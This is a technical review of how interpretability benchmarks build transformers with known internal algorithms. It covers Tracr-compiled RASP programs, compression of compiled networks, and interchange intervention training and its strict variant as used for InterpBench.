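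5. It builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own dimensions, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. The frac_prevs network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, including one for the BOS token and one that always contains 1 and serves as a constant. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

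Until the last step, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as "tokens:x" or "is_x". Researchers can later check an interpretability method's findings against these labels.

Most of the engineering is in the third step. For categorical variables, Tracr builds MLPs that act as lookup tables. For numerical ones, the first part of the MLP sorts the input into narrow bins, and the second part gives the output for each bin, so the result can be an approximation. To build an attention head, Tracr turns the select table into a matrix of attention scores. Lindner and colleagues define it as

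$$W_{QK} = 100\,\big(\tilde W_{QK} + W_{BOS}\big)$$

The first matrix, $\tilde W_{QK}$, gives a score of 1 to every selected pair of positions and 0 to every other pair. The second gives the BOS token a score of 1/2, or 1 if the head should always include it. The default factor of 100 increases the differences between scores.

Suppose the head is at the third position of x, a, c, x. The first three tokens have scores of 100, the last has 0 and the BOS token has 50. Attention converts scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the three selected tokens get about a third of the weight each and the BOS token gets about $6 \times 10^{-23}$. If a selector picks no token, the BOS token has the highest score and gets nearly all the weight, which gives the head a harmless default. A second matrix, $W_{OV}$, copies the average of the is_x values into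 the frac_prevs dimension.

The BOS token also makes it possible to count selected tokens, which attention cannot do directly because it only averages. For selector_width, Tracr builds a head that attends to the BOS token and the selected tokens, and reads a 1 from the BOS token and 0 from the rest. If the selector picks $w$ tokens, the average is $x = 1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP computes $w = 1/x - 1$. With three selected tokens, the head outputs 1/4 and the MLP turns this into 3.

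Another program from Lindner and colleagues, sort_unique, uses this trick to sort a list of numbers that has no repeats. For each token, the first head and the first MLP count the smaller tokens, and the network stores this count in a variable called target_pos. For the input 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from 0. The second head then moves each number to its position.

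### What a tester knows about a compiled network

For every variable in the program, a tester knows which dimensions hold it, which component writes it and which components read it, so they can score a method that returns nodes, edges or directions. In frac_prevs, the first MLP reads the tokens from the embedding, the second-layer head reads the positions from the embedding and the markers from the MLP, and the output reads from the head. These connections are the true edges, so a reported edge to or from an idle component is a false positive.

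Such detailed knowledge can also show when a method's results are misleading. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activity, often to find where the network represents that variable. In the frac_prevs network, a probe for is_x would work perfectly on the input embedding, before the MLP has computed anything, because the tokens:x dimension already contains the same information. In a learned network, a researcher might wrongly conclude from this result that the embedding already contains the variable the later head uses. Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest trying probes on compiled networks to learn how to interpret their results on other networks.

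The program describes the network very accurately but not perfectly. Unselected tokens get tiny attention weights instead of zero, and MLPs for numerical variables only approximate their functions. Tracr also fails to produce equivalent weights for some programs, so benchmark builders who use it have to test each network against its program.

### How compiled networks differ from learned ones

Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, which is rare in learned networks. Tracr also reserves dimensions for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses it, so its networks have no superposition.

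The features also line up with the individual dimensions of the stream, so anyone can read is_x from a single number. Lindner and colleagues point out that this alignment is easy to hide by rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it. The rotation spreads each variable over many dimensions without changing the output. But the variables would still be at right angles to one another, so the rotation makes the network harder to read by eye without making it more like a learned one in other respects.

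Attention is also close to all-or-nothing, which could matter for gradient-based methods such as EAP. When the second head of sort_unique moves a number to its place, the chosen token has a score of 100, the BOS token has 50 and the other tokens have 0. The chosen token's weight is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ below 1, and a small change in its score barely changes that weight. EAP would therefore give almost no importance to target_pos as a signal for choosing tokens, even though replacing that signal would scramble the output. The factor of 100 in Tracr's formula would cause this failure.

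RASP's selectors are binary, so the language cannot describe attention that gives most of its weight to one token and some to another. A RASP program also maps each input to a definite output, whereas language models produce probabilities for the next token. Many of their components only raise or lower some of these probabilities, as the name-handling heads in the IOI circuit do. Lindner and colleagues say that RASP, and therefore Tracr, cannot model this kind of computation without an extension.

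Most language models use layer norm or a similar step to rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, but Tracr's networks have no such step. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists other assumptions in Tracr that newer models violate. For example, Tracr needs MLPs with biases (constants added to their inputs) and absolute position information, but many recent models drop the biases and encode positions by rotating vectors inside the attention heads.

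The program may also be unlike anything training would find. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight tasks they had written RASP programs for, using the number of layers and heads each program required. The best network reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of the tasks, but its attention patterns fully matched the program on only one, counting how often each token occurs. On sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program needed still averaged 99.0%. These networks seem to have exploited the small alphabet by counting every token and working out the sorted order from the counts. A compiled sorting network therefore shows one way a transformer could sort, but trained transformers may sort differently.

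Later compilers have made the process more efficient and extended it to larger models. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA, a compiler by Shaw and colleagues, so that it can store a two-valued variable in one dimension instead of two. Other projects write compiled circuits into existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* does this without gradient descent, and fewer than 0.06% of the weights it writes are non-zero. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a small trained network into added layers of a larger model. Ordinary training produced the surrounding models in these projects, which makes them realistic but leaves their own algorithms unknown.

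### Using language models to write the programs

A benchmark needs many networks, and RASP programs are slow to write by hand. Randomly combining RASP operations produces many programs easily, but they are often hard to understand and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried having language models write the programs instead.

Thurnherr and Scheurer chose 121 simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another. One replaces each element with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. They asked a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each algorithm. 49 of its programs were correct, and they wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, although the longest uses 43. The largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters.

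Thurnherr and Scheurer put each program through five checks. The program had to run without errors and match the output of an equivalent Python function on 1,000 test inputs. It then had to pass Tracr's validator, which rejects some programs that would not turn into equivalent weights, and compile without errors such as division by zero. Finally, the compiled network had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs. This last check compares only inputs and outputs, so the evidence about the network's internal steps still comes from the compiler.

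To measure how well language models write RASP, Thurnherr and Scheurer used 20 of the programs as examples in the prompt and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo had five attempts at each task and solved 57 of the 101 in RASP. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Much of the gap is probably because RASP is rare in training data. Most of the successes were short programs. On a score that gave longer programs more weight, GPT-4-turbo got 0.29 out of 1, and GPT-4o, the best model, got 0.31.

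The models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to do better. By 2026, language models could write the weights directly, without writing a program first. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they receive a game's description and source code and produce a network that plays it. One of these networks uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights have values in the hundreds, so its units act like on/off switches.

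The paper suggests that networks with known mechanisms like these could help test interpretability methods. But the mechanism is less certain when a language model writes the weights directly than when a compiler produces them. Tracr translates each operation by fixed rules that anyone can inspect. For the directly written network, the account of what each unit does comes from design notes that the language model wrote before the weights, and these notes could be wrong or incomplete. A tester would have to check the notes against the network, which is still a form of reverse engineering, though it is easier when only a few hundred weights are non-zero.

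Adding programs to a benchmark makes it more varied, but it doesn't make each network more realistic. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but advise against using it to develop them, partly because it is small and partly because its weights are so unlike learned ones.

### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues were the first to try to make the internals of compiled networks more realistic. They used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so that variables would have to share them, as variables in language models are thought to do.

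If the original stream has $D$ dimensions and the compressed one has $d$, the compression consists of a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is the direction that one of the original dimensions gets in the smaller stream. Whenever a component writes to the stream, $W$ converts its output to $d$ dimensions, and whenever a component reads from the stream, the transpose $W^T$ converts it back to $D$. Every layer uses the same $W$. Lindner and colleagues froze all the other weights and trained $W$ to minimise the average over inputs $x$ of

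$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(W,x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}(W,x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

The first term measures how far the compressed network's final output is from the compiled network's. The second does the same for the output of every layer, where $h_i$ is the output of layer $i$ in the compiled network and $\hat h_{W,i}$ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The first term alone would allow any computation that gave the right answers, so the second is meant to keep the intermediate steps the same. Training took between one and four hours on two processor cores.

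The frac_prevs network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing noticeably worse. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer (tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly had their own directions. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the task only requires knowing whether a token is an x. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not separate useful features from useless ones in this way.

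The position markers were stored in overlapping directions. This does little harm because a token has only one position, so its markers are never active together. For example, three markers can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When the network writes the first marker and reads all three back, it gets 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the correct marker still has the highest value. If the first two markers were active together, it would get 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and both would be weaker. The directions for is_x and tokens:x also overlapped, apparently because they contain the same information. Lindner and colleagues note that earlier studies of superposition had not covered variables that depend on each other like this.

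On sort_unique, however, the second term of the loss did not preserve the compiled computation. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled network, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable target_pos, which the compiled network stores as a one-hot vector (in a list of four, place 2 is 0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed network used only one dimension for it, which suggests that it stored the place as a single number.

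This leaves a tester without a reliable answer key for the variable. A method that reports that the network stores each number's place as a quantity along one direction is probably right, but a tester who relies on Tracr's labels would mark it wrong. The same tester would accept a report of a one-hot vector, which describes the network before compression. To correct the key, someone would have to reverse-engineer the compressed network, which compilation was supposed to make unnecessary.

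Part of the key may remain correct after compression, which changes only $W$. A component whose output weights are all zero still contributes nothing, so a list of idle nodes would still be accurate. A compressed network might therefore be usable for testing methods that return nodes, though it is unsuitable for testing methods that look for the form in which a variable is stored. Lindner and colleagues did not test this with interventions.

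They could have made the compression more flexible by training a separate matrix for each layer or training the other weights too. They expected this to make the network more realistic but to enforce the original computation less strictly. The sorting result shows that even a little freedom can cause a problem, since gradient descent controlled only one matrix and the loss penalised differences at every layer.

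Lindner and colleagues called the result a setback for building compression into the compiler, but they also thought that differences between a compiled network and its compressed version could show how networks naturally represent a computation, without anyone having to reverse-engineer an entire model. In this case, they could trace the change to one variable because they knew what every layer was supposed to output. Tracr could not have made this change itself, because its attention heads can only select by categorical variables. The program would not have compiled if a programmer had tried to store target_pos as a number.

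*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) casts doubt on how much superposition this kind of compression can produce. It compressed Tracr networks for reversing and sorting sequences, and trained ordinary networks of the same shape from scratch. Both kinds ended up with about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting, whereas the compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions. Shrinking the stream further reduced the number of features rather than packing more of them into each dimension, and eventually the network stopped working.

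This is probably because superposition depends on features being inactive most of the time, as rare topics are in a language model, and a sorting algorithm uses most of its variables on every input. The overlapping position markers in frac_prevs don't contradict this, because a few directions can overlap even in a network that has no more features than dimensions overall. The agreement with networks trained from scratch is encouraging for Tracr, because it means compression removed the compiler's waste and left a realistic number of features for the task. But it also means that compressing a small sorting network further won't make it a good test of methods for untangling superposition. A good test would require tasks with many more features, most of them rarely active.

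### Training from a known starting point

Another way to make a compiled network more realistic is to train it further with gradient descent. The hope is that its weights will become more like those of an ordinarily trained network before training replaces the compiled algorithm.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) took Tracr networks that could already perform one task and trained them further on another. In a network with a compiled sorting step, larger learning rates (the size of each training step) could destroy the ability to sort. At a very small learning rate, the sorting step survived and the network learned to read its answer from a different part of the stream. In a counting network, the ability to count the letter *a* survived even at the larger rates but appeared in a different output channel. When the new training data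 contained a misleading shortcut, the network kept its old ability and added what the paper calls a wrapper, a small change in very few neurons that alters the network's behavior.

In most of these cases, a tester who knew only the original program would check interpretability methods against a wrong description of the network. Sometimes the algorithm was gone, and sometimes it was intact but the output no longer depended on it in the same way. The tester could not tell which had happened from the network's accuracy on the new task.

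Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, tried to limit the damage from training by penalising movement away from the starting weights. They use the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for the problem that a network whose architecture is designed around an algorithm may not carry out that algorithm after training. Their networks are texture classifiers rather than transformers and were not intended as a benchmark, but the study is relevant because it measures how much a network can improve through training while staying close to a known algorithm.

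They set the starting weights so that the network exactly computes the scattering transform, an existing algorithm for describing images. The algorithm slides wavelets, which are small ripples of various sizes and orientations, over the image and records how strongly each one responds. It then applies more wavelets to these responses and averages the results over regions of the image. This suits textures because the same pattern recurs throughout the image, so an average over one image says a lot about the texture in general. Training then minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty

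$$\lambda\,\lVert \Theta - \Theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\Theta_0$ contains the starting weights, $\Theta$ the current ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical reason for keeping the weights close to their starting values. Under a condition on how sensitive the network is to small changes in its weights, they prove a limit on how much worse it can do on new images than on its training images. The limit is roughly proportional to $R$, the distance the weights may move, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, so halving $R$ would give about the same guarantee with a quarter of the images. They use the result to guide how they design the training and do not calculate a numerical guarantee for the finished networks.

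With all the training data, the networks classified the following percentages of test images correctly on three of the four datasets:

| Network | DTD (textures) | EuroSAT (satellite images) | MINC-2500 (materials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, no further training of its filters | 35.4 | 87.1 | 40.6 |
| Trained from the algorithm, λ = 1 | 40.8 | 92.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained from the algorithm, λ = 0.1 | 42.3 | 93.2 | 53.3 |
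| Trained from the algorithm, no penalty | 43.3 | 94.5 | 57.2 |
| Trained from random weights, no penalty | 34.1 | 92.0 | 55.4 |

Starting from the algorithm clearly helped on DTD, and it helped even more when data were scarce. With 0.5% of the EuroSAT training data, the network that started from the algorithm reached 64.8% accuracy without a penalty, against 45.4% from random weights. But the penalty reduced accuracy on all three datasets in the table. The drop was largest on MINC-2500, the dataset least like the textures the algorithm was designed for, where the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

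Zhang and colleagues checked whether the algorithm was still intact after training by testing whether the filters were still wavelets. Every wavelet averages to zero, but the filters of networks trained from random weights clearly did not. In the networks that started from the algorithm, most filters' averages stayed much closer to zero, although the worst ones drifted further as training data increased. Each filter also remained fairly similar to some member of the wavelet family used at the start. The filters' sizes and orientations hardly changed with the strongest penalty, but changed considerably on three of the four datasets when there was no penalty.

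These checks support the paper's claim that the network "roughly retains" its original interpretation, but a benchmark needs more than a rough match. On MINC-2500, accuracy still rose from 40.6% to 50.0% under the strongest penalty. The original algorithm does not explain that gain, so the trained network must be doing something useful that is missing from its description. Training also allowed the network to combine information from different colour channels, which the original algorithm processes separately. An interpretability method that correctly detected this mixing would report something absent from the original algorithm, which serves as the answer key.

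Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of how much an algorithm has changed. Rotating the residual stream of a compiled transformer, as described earlier, can change its weights a lot without changing the computation. Conversely, a small change in the weights can matter a lot if it affects a step that all the others depend on. A penalty on distance would therefore discourage the rotation, even though it is harmless, and could allow the small, harmful change.

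Another approach is to constrain what the network computes but let gradient descent learn all the weights. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on three of their harder tasks with an extra loss term that penalized differences between the network's attention patterns and those of the RASP program. The trained networks had attention patterns similar to the program's and were more than 99% accurate on all three tasks, including one on which the best network without the extra loss had reached only 96%. But the extra loss did not constrain what the heads copied from the positions they attended to, or what the MLP layers did with that information.

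## Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

Weiss and colleagues constrained only the attention patterns, whereas interchange intervention training (IIT) constrains how chosen nodes affect the output. It trains the network so that replacing a chosen node's output with that node's output on another input changes the final answer exactly as the algorithm requires. It does not constrain the computation inside the node. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced IIT to help networks handle unfamiliar inputs. Gupta and colleagues later adapted it to build test networks for interpretability methods.

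### Swapping values during training

A researcher who uses IIT has to supply the algorithm and an alignment between its variables and the network's nodes. In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a network has to add three numbers. The algorithm adds the first two, stores the result as S1, and then adds the third. The researcher assigns S1 to one node. With 1, 3, 5 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input, a training step goes as follows:

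1. Run the algorithm on the source and record S1, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S1 to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14, and this becomes the target.
3. Run the network on the source and store the output of the node assigned to S1.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace that node's output with the stored one.
5. Measure how far the network's output is from 14, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

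The algorithm supplies the correct answer for every swap, so nobody has to label the swapped cases by hand. In the notation used earlier for causal abstraction, the loss for a variable $V$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

where Loss is any ordinary measure of error, such as the squared difference. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own term of this kind.

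In the last step, the error passes backwards through the network and splits at the swapped node, with one branch entering the run on the base and the other the run on the source. This changes the weights before the node so that it carries 4 + 5, and the weights after it so that the network uses whatever sum the node carries.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example in which the network's answers are right before IIT begins but its internal steps are not. The network has to output "true" only if both of its inputs, $p$ and $q$, are true (1 rather than 0). It has two hidden nodes,

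$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q$$

and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. Only two true inputs reach that total, so the network is right on all four possible inputs. The algorithm copies $p$ into one variable and $q$ into another, then checks that both are true. The alignment assigns the first variable to $h_1$ and the second to $h_2$.

Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false). If $h_1$ takes its value from the source, the algorithm outputs "true", because both of its variables are now true. But the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". There are 32 swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables), and the network gets 6 of them wrong. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which it agrees with the algorithm, is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised the two largest weights to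 about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusted the final step, and the network then got all 32 swaps right.

The values $h_1 = 0.45$ and $h_2 = 0.5$ each occur on some real input, but only the swap produces them together. IIT therefore trains networks partly on internal states that never occur in ordinary training, which is one way its networks could end up different from ordinarily trained ones.

### What a low IIT loss guarantees

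Geiger and colleagues prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the IIT loss is zero. The loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so a total of zero means that every swap gives the right output. A network can also reach 100% IIA with a loss above zero, as the tiny network did, because its outputs only have to fall on the right side of the threshold.

In practice, researchers train and test on a sample of pairs, and success on one set of inputs may not extend to another. Geiger and colleagues encountered this problem with a visual task where each input shows four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images had digits in positions where those digits never appeared during training.

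| Training method | Correct answers on test images | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary training plus probes for the variables | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| IIT with swaps only within the same quarter of the image | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| IIT that also allows swaps between quarters | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

The second row comes from networks also trained to make each variable easy to read from its assigned node. This added objective hardly changed IIA, presumably because a node can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use in the way the algorithm requires.

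The third row matters more for benchmarks because that network matched the algorithm on 99.5% of swaps between training images but only 16.9% of swaps between test images. A near-perfect IIA is therefore evidence that a network follows its algorithm on inputs like those used to measure it. A tester who runs an interpretability method on other inputs can't assume that the network still follows the algorithm.

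Training also has to be able to achieve the alignment. In the digit task, IIT worked when Geiger and colleagues assigned each digit to the part of an early layer directly above its image, but not when they used layers close to the output. In BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, they trained a variable that compares phrases from two sentences. Accuracy was lower when they assigned the variable to the first few layers and nearly perfect from layer 6 onwards. Compiled networks help because the compiler has already found an order of layers in which a transformer can carry out the program.

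### What IIT leaves unchecked

The IIT loss only covers swaps on nodes that stand for a variable. Gupta and colleagues show how the other nodes can interfere, using a network that has to compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that the circuit node computes $a = 3x + 2$, the other two compute $n_1 = x$ and $n_2 = -x$, and the network outputs

$$a + n_1 + n_2$$

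The two outside nodes cancel, so the output is correct for every x. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping $a$ gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the algorithm. Every other pair also matches, so the IIT loss is exactly zero. But swapping $n_1$ alone gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should stay at 5 because $n_1$ has no role in the algorithm.

A benchmark that used this network would penalise good methods. Its answer key would list $a$ as the only node in the circuit. If a method identified $n_1$ as important because replacing it changed the output, the method would be right about the network, but its answer would count as an error.

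In a later retrospective, Gupta argues that the proof by Geiger and colleagues establishes less than they claimed. Geiger and colleagues call the result a "constructive abstraction", a term from Beckers and Halpern, but that definition also covers interventions on nodes outside the alignment. Gupta includes a formal counterexample, written by the language model Claude, and the 3x + 2 network shows the same problem. The proof is correct for the swaps it considers, but a benchmark needs the wider guarantee because its answer key also lists which nodes do nothing.

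### Strict IIT

Gupta and colleagues closed the gap with strict IIT (SIIT), which also swaps nodes outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. If $n$ is an outside node and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base, the strictness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, n)\big)$$

SIIT combines this strictness loss with the IIT loss and a behaviour loss, which measures the error on the base when nothing is swapped. For the 3x + 2 network, with the same base and source as before and squared error, the behaviour loss and the IIT loss are both 0, but the strictness loss for $n_1$ is (8 − 5)² = 9. Gradient descent can reduce the strictness loss by making $n_1$ vary less with x.

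In the original version of SIIT, each pair of inputs leads to three updates of the weights:

1. Pick a variable of the algorithm at random, swap it in the algorithm and in the network, and update the weights to reduce the IIT loss.
2. Pick one outside node at random, swap it in the network, and update the weights to reduce the strictness loss.
3. Run the network on the base without a swap, and update the weights to reduce the behaviour loss.

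The losses trade off against each other to some extent. In a test on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues kept the weights on the IIT and behaviour losses at 1 and varied the weight on the strictness loss. A weight of 0.5 worked best on average. With lower weights, nodes outside the circuit had more influence on the output, and with higher weights, the circuit nodes followed the algorithm less closely. The best weight depends on the task. For the 16 main networks in their benchmark, they used weights between 0.4 and 10, with the highest for frac_prevs.

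They also tried more direct fixes, such as freezing the weights outside the circuit or stopping gradients from flowing there. According to Gupta, none worked as well. One possible reason is that the networks start from random weights and have a small residual stream, so nodes outside the circuit add noise to the dimensions the circuit needs. Freezing those nodes would preserve the noise, whereas the strictness loss made some of their outputs much smaller.

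The strictness loss still allows an outside node to contribute a constant. Suppose $a = 3x$, $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 0$. The network computes 3x + 2 correctly, swapping in the value of $a$ from x = 4 gives 12 + 2 = 14, and swapping $n_1$ changes nothing because it is 2 on every input. All three losses are zero, yet the circuit node $a$ alone does not compute 3x + 2, and replacing $n_1$ with zero would make every answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that outside nodes can contribute in this way, and that a node that is constant on the task's inputs may vary on others.

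### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained with SIIT. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a RASP program that Tracr compiled. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining network follows the simplified IOI circuit.

For each of the 85 networks, the compiled transformer serves as the high-level model. Its attention heads and MLPs are the variables, and running it with a swap gives the target for the IIT loss. SIIT trains a new transformer from random starting weights. The compiled transformer usually has one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the new one up to four, each half the size of a compiled head. They assigned each compiled MLP to the new transformer's MLP in the same layer, and each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

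The extra heads give the benchmark true negatives, which a method has to leave out of its circuit. For example, the frac_prevs circuit has two nodes. If the new network has four heads in each of its two layers, it has ten nodes, and eight of them should do nothing. Because the assignment is random, a method can't do well just by favouring the first head in each layer.

Gupta and colleagues generated between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs for each task and used the compiled network's outputs as the correct answers. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor. They trained the 16 main networks until both IIA and strict IIA (SIIA) reached 100% on separate validation data. SIIA is the share of swaps on outside nodes that leave the output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained the other 69 later with a modified procedure, and these finished with at least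 99.6% on both measures.

The IOI network has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit was not a RASP program, so Gupta and colleagues coded it by hand. They assigned each of the circuit's three steps to an entire layer, which makes the alignment coarser. For example, it specifies which layer detects the repeated name, but not which of that layer's four heads does.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, reviewed the tasks then in the benchmark and concluded that some did not work as intended and others involved "pure memorization". They considered five tasks the most robust, including frac_prevs and a task that removes consecutive duplicates. They did not list the memorised tasks, but one likely example is checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, which a network can do by storing an answer for every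 word in its vocabulary.

SIIT may also fail to produce a usable network for a given program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 candidates from TracrBench and kept only the 8 that passed a reconstruction check. That number depends on both how well SIIT worked and how strict the check was, so it is not a general success rate. Anyone who extends the benchmark will still need to test whether the training succeeded for each new network.

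### Swapping several outside nodes at once

The original strictness loss swaps one outside node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso pointed out that a network could evade this loss if its outside nodes compensated for each other. Researchers call this backup behaviour and have observed it in language models.

The 3x + 2 task can show how this might happen. Suppose that $a = 3x + 2$ as before, but that $n_1$ and $n_2$ both compute x. The last step also receives x directly from the input, as later layers of a transformer can through the residual stream. It compares $n_1$ and $n_2$ with x, takes the closer one, which we can call $m$, and outputs

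$$a - x + m$$

When nothing is swapped, $m$ equals x and the output is correct. If $n_1$ is swapped, the last step uses $n_2$, and vice versa. Only a swap of both nodes exposes the dependence, because the last step then has no correct copy to fall back on. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, this backup network and the earlier network with cancelling nodes give the following outputs:

| Nodes swapped | Required output | Network with cancelling nodes | Network with backup |
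|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $a$ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| $n_1$ | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| $n_2$ | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| $n_1$ and $n_2$ | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Swapping one node at a time detects the cancelling nodes but misses the backup. Always swapping both would do the opposite. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore include each outside node in the swap with a probability of 50%. With two outside nodes, exactly one is swapped half the time and both a quarter of the time, so training penalises both the network with cancelling nodes and the network with a backup.

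Larger groups of nodes are harder to detect. If eight outside nodes could all compensate for each other, only 1 in 256 random subsets would include all eight. Gupta says the approach does not scale easily, partly because the number of interventions grows exponentially if researchers try to check them all.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso raised backup behaviour as a possibility but did not show that networks trained with the original loss had developed it. Gupta and colleagues still adopted swapping random subsets of outside nodes to train the 69 later networks in InterpBench. They had trained the 16 main networks, which they used to compare circuit-discovery methods, by swapping one outside node at a time, so a perfect SIIA does not rule out backup in those networks.

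The other main change was to add the three losses together and update the weights once per batch. With three separate updates, each step can partly undo the one before. Gupta and colleagues had found that a combined update worked worse, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso got the same result with the optimiser's default settings. The combined update worked once they set the optimiser to average past gradient sizes over roughly 10 updates instead of roughly 1,000. They also made the IIA check more thorough by averaging over every circuit node, whereas the earlier code tested one node per validation batch.

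### Several circuits in one MLP

Each network in InterpBench performs only one task, whereas language models perform many and often have polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To separate such mixtures, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activity down into simpler features. The networks in InterpBench have too few features to test sparse autoencoders properly.

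Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained networks in which several known circuits pass through the same MLP. They started with four tasks:

- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced
- deciding whether it contains more left than right parentheses
- removing a token that repeats the one before it
- removing any token that has appeared earlier in the sequence

They first trained a separate network on each task to check that a transformer could follow the algorithm they had designed. Then they combined tasks in a single network. Each input begins with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. Each task's circuit has its own attention heads, but the circuits share MLPs.

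Swaps between tasks could give an algorithm tokens it had no rule for. For example, if the base is a string of parentheses and the source is a string of letters, replacing the base's task label with the source's makes the algorithm for letters process parentheses. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced each invalid token with a random one from the right vocabulary.

Random strings of parentheses are almost never balanced, so a network trained on them can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". A string is balanced if it passes two checks: it has equal numbers of left and right parentheses, and it never has more right than left ones at any point along the way. Anders and Garriga-Alonso included many strings that fail only one check, such as "())(", which has equal numbers but closes a parenthesis too early. Swapping the failed result for a pass changes the answer to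 "balanced". If a string fails both checks, swapping one result leaves the answer "unbalanced", so the network learns little from it.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted polysemanticity to arise through training, so they did not force several variables onto the same neurons. But they did not test whether any neurons in the finished networks had become polysemantic. Although the tasks shared an MLP, there were so few that gradient descent might have given each task its own group of neurons, leaving no mixture for a sparse autoencoder to separate.

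If a sparse autoencoder fails to find the expected variables in a network trained with SIIT, the autoencoder may have missed them, or SIIT may not have produced the intended computation. To tell which, a tester would need evidence from another source about how the network stores its variables.

### What training imposes and what it leaves open

SIIT determines which node carries each variable and how the output responds when that node is swapped, but not how the node represents the variable. In frac_prevs, Tracr uses a 1 or a 0 in a single dimension to mark whether each token is an x. A network trained with SIIT could instead use any two distinguishable patterns spread over many dimensions, because a swap replaces the first MLP's entire output, including the pattern.

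This makes the answer key less detailed than a compiled network's, but also less likely to be wrong. Compressing Lindner and colleagues' sorting network made the compiler's label for target_pos unreliable, because the encoding appeared to change. An SIIT answer key for the same program would only assign target_pos to a particular MLP, and that assignment would be correct under either encoding.

Gradient descent also determines the computation inside each node. An attention head can pass on a variable by changing which positions it reads, what it copies from them, or both. SIIT does not constrain which of these the head does, so Gupta and colleagues train and score their networks at the level of whole heads. Training can likewise arrange an MLP's neurons in any way that produces the required output.

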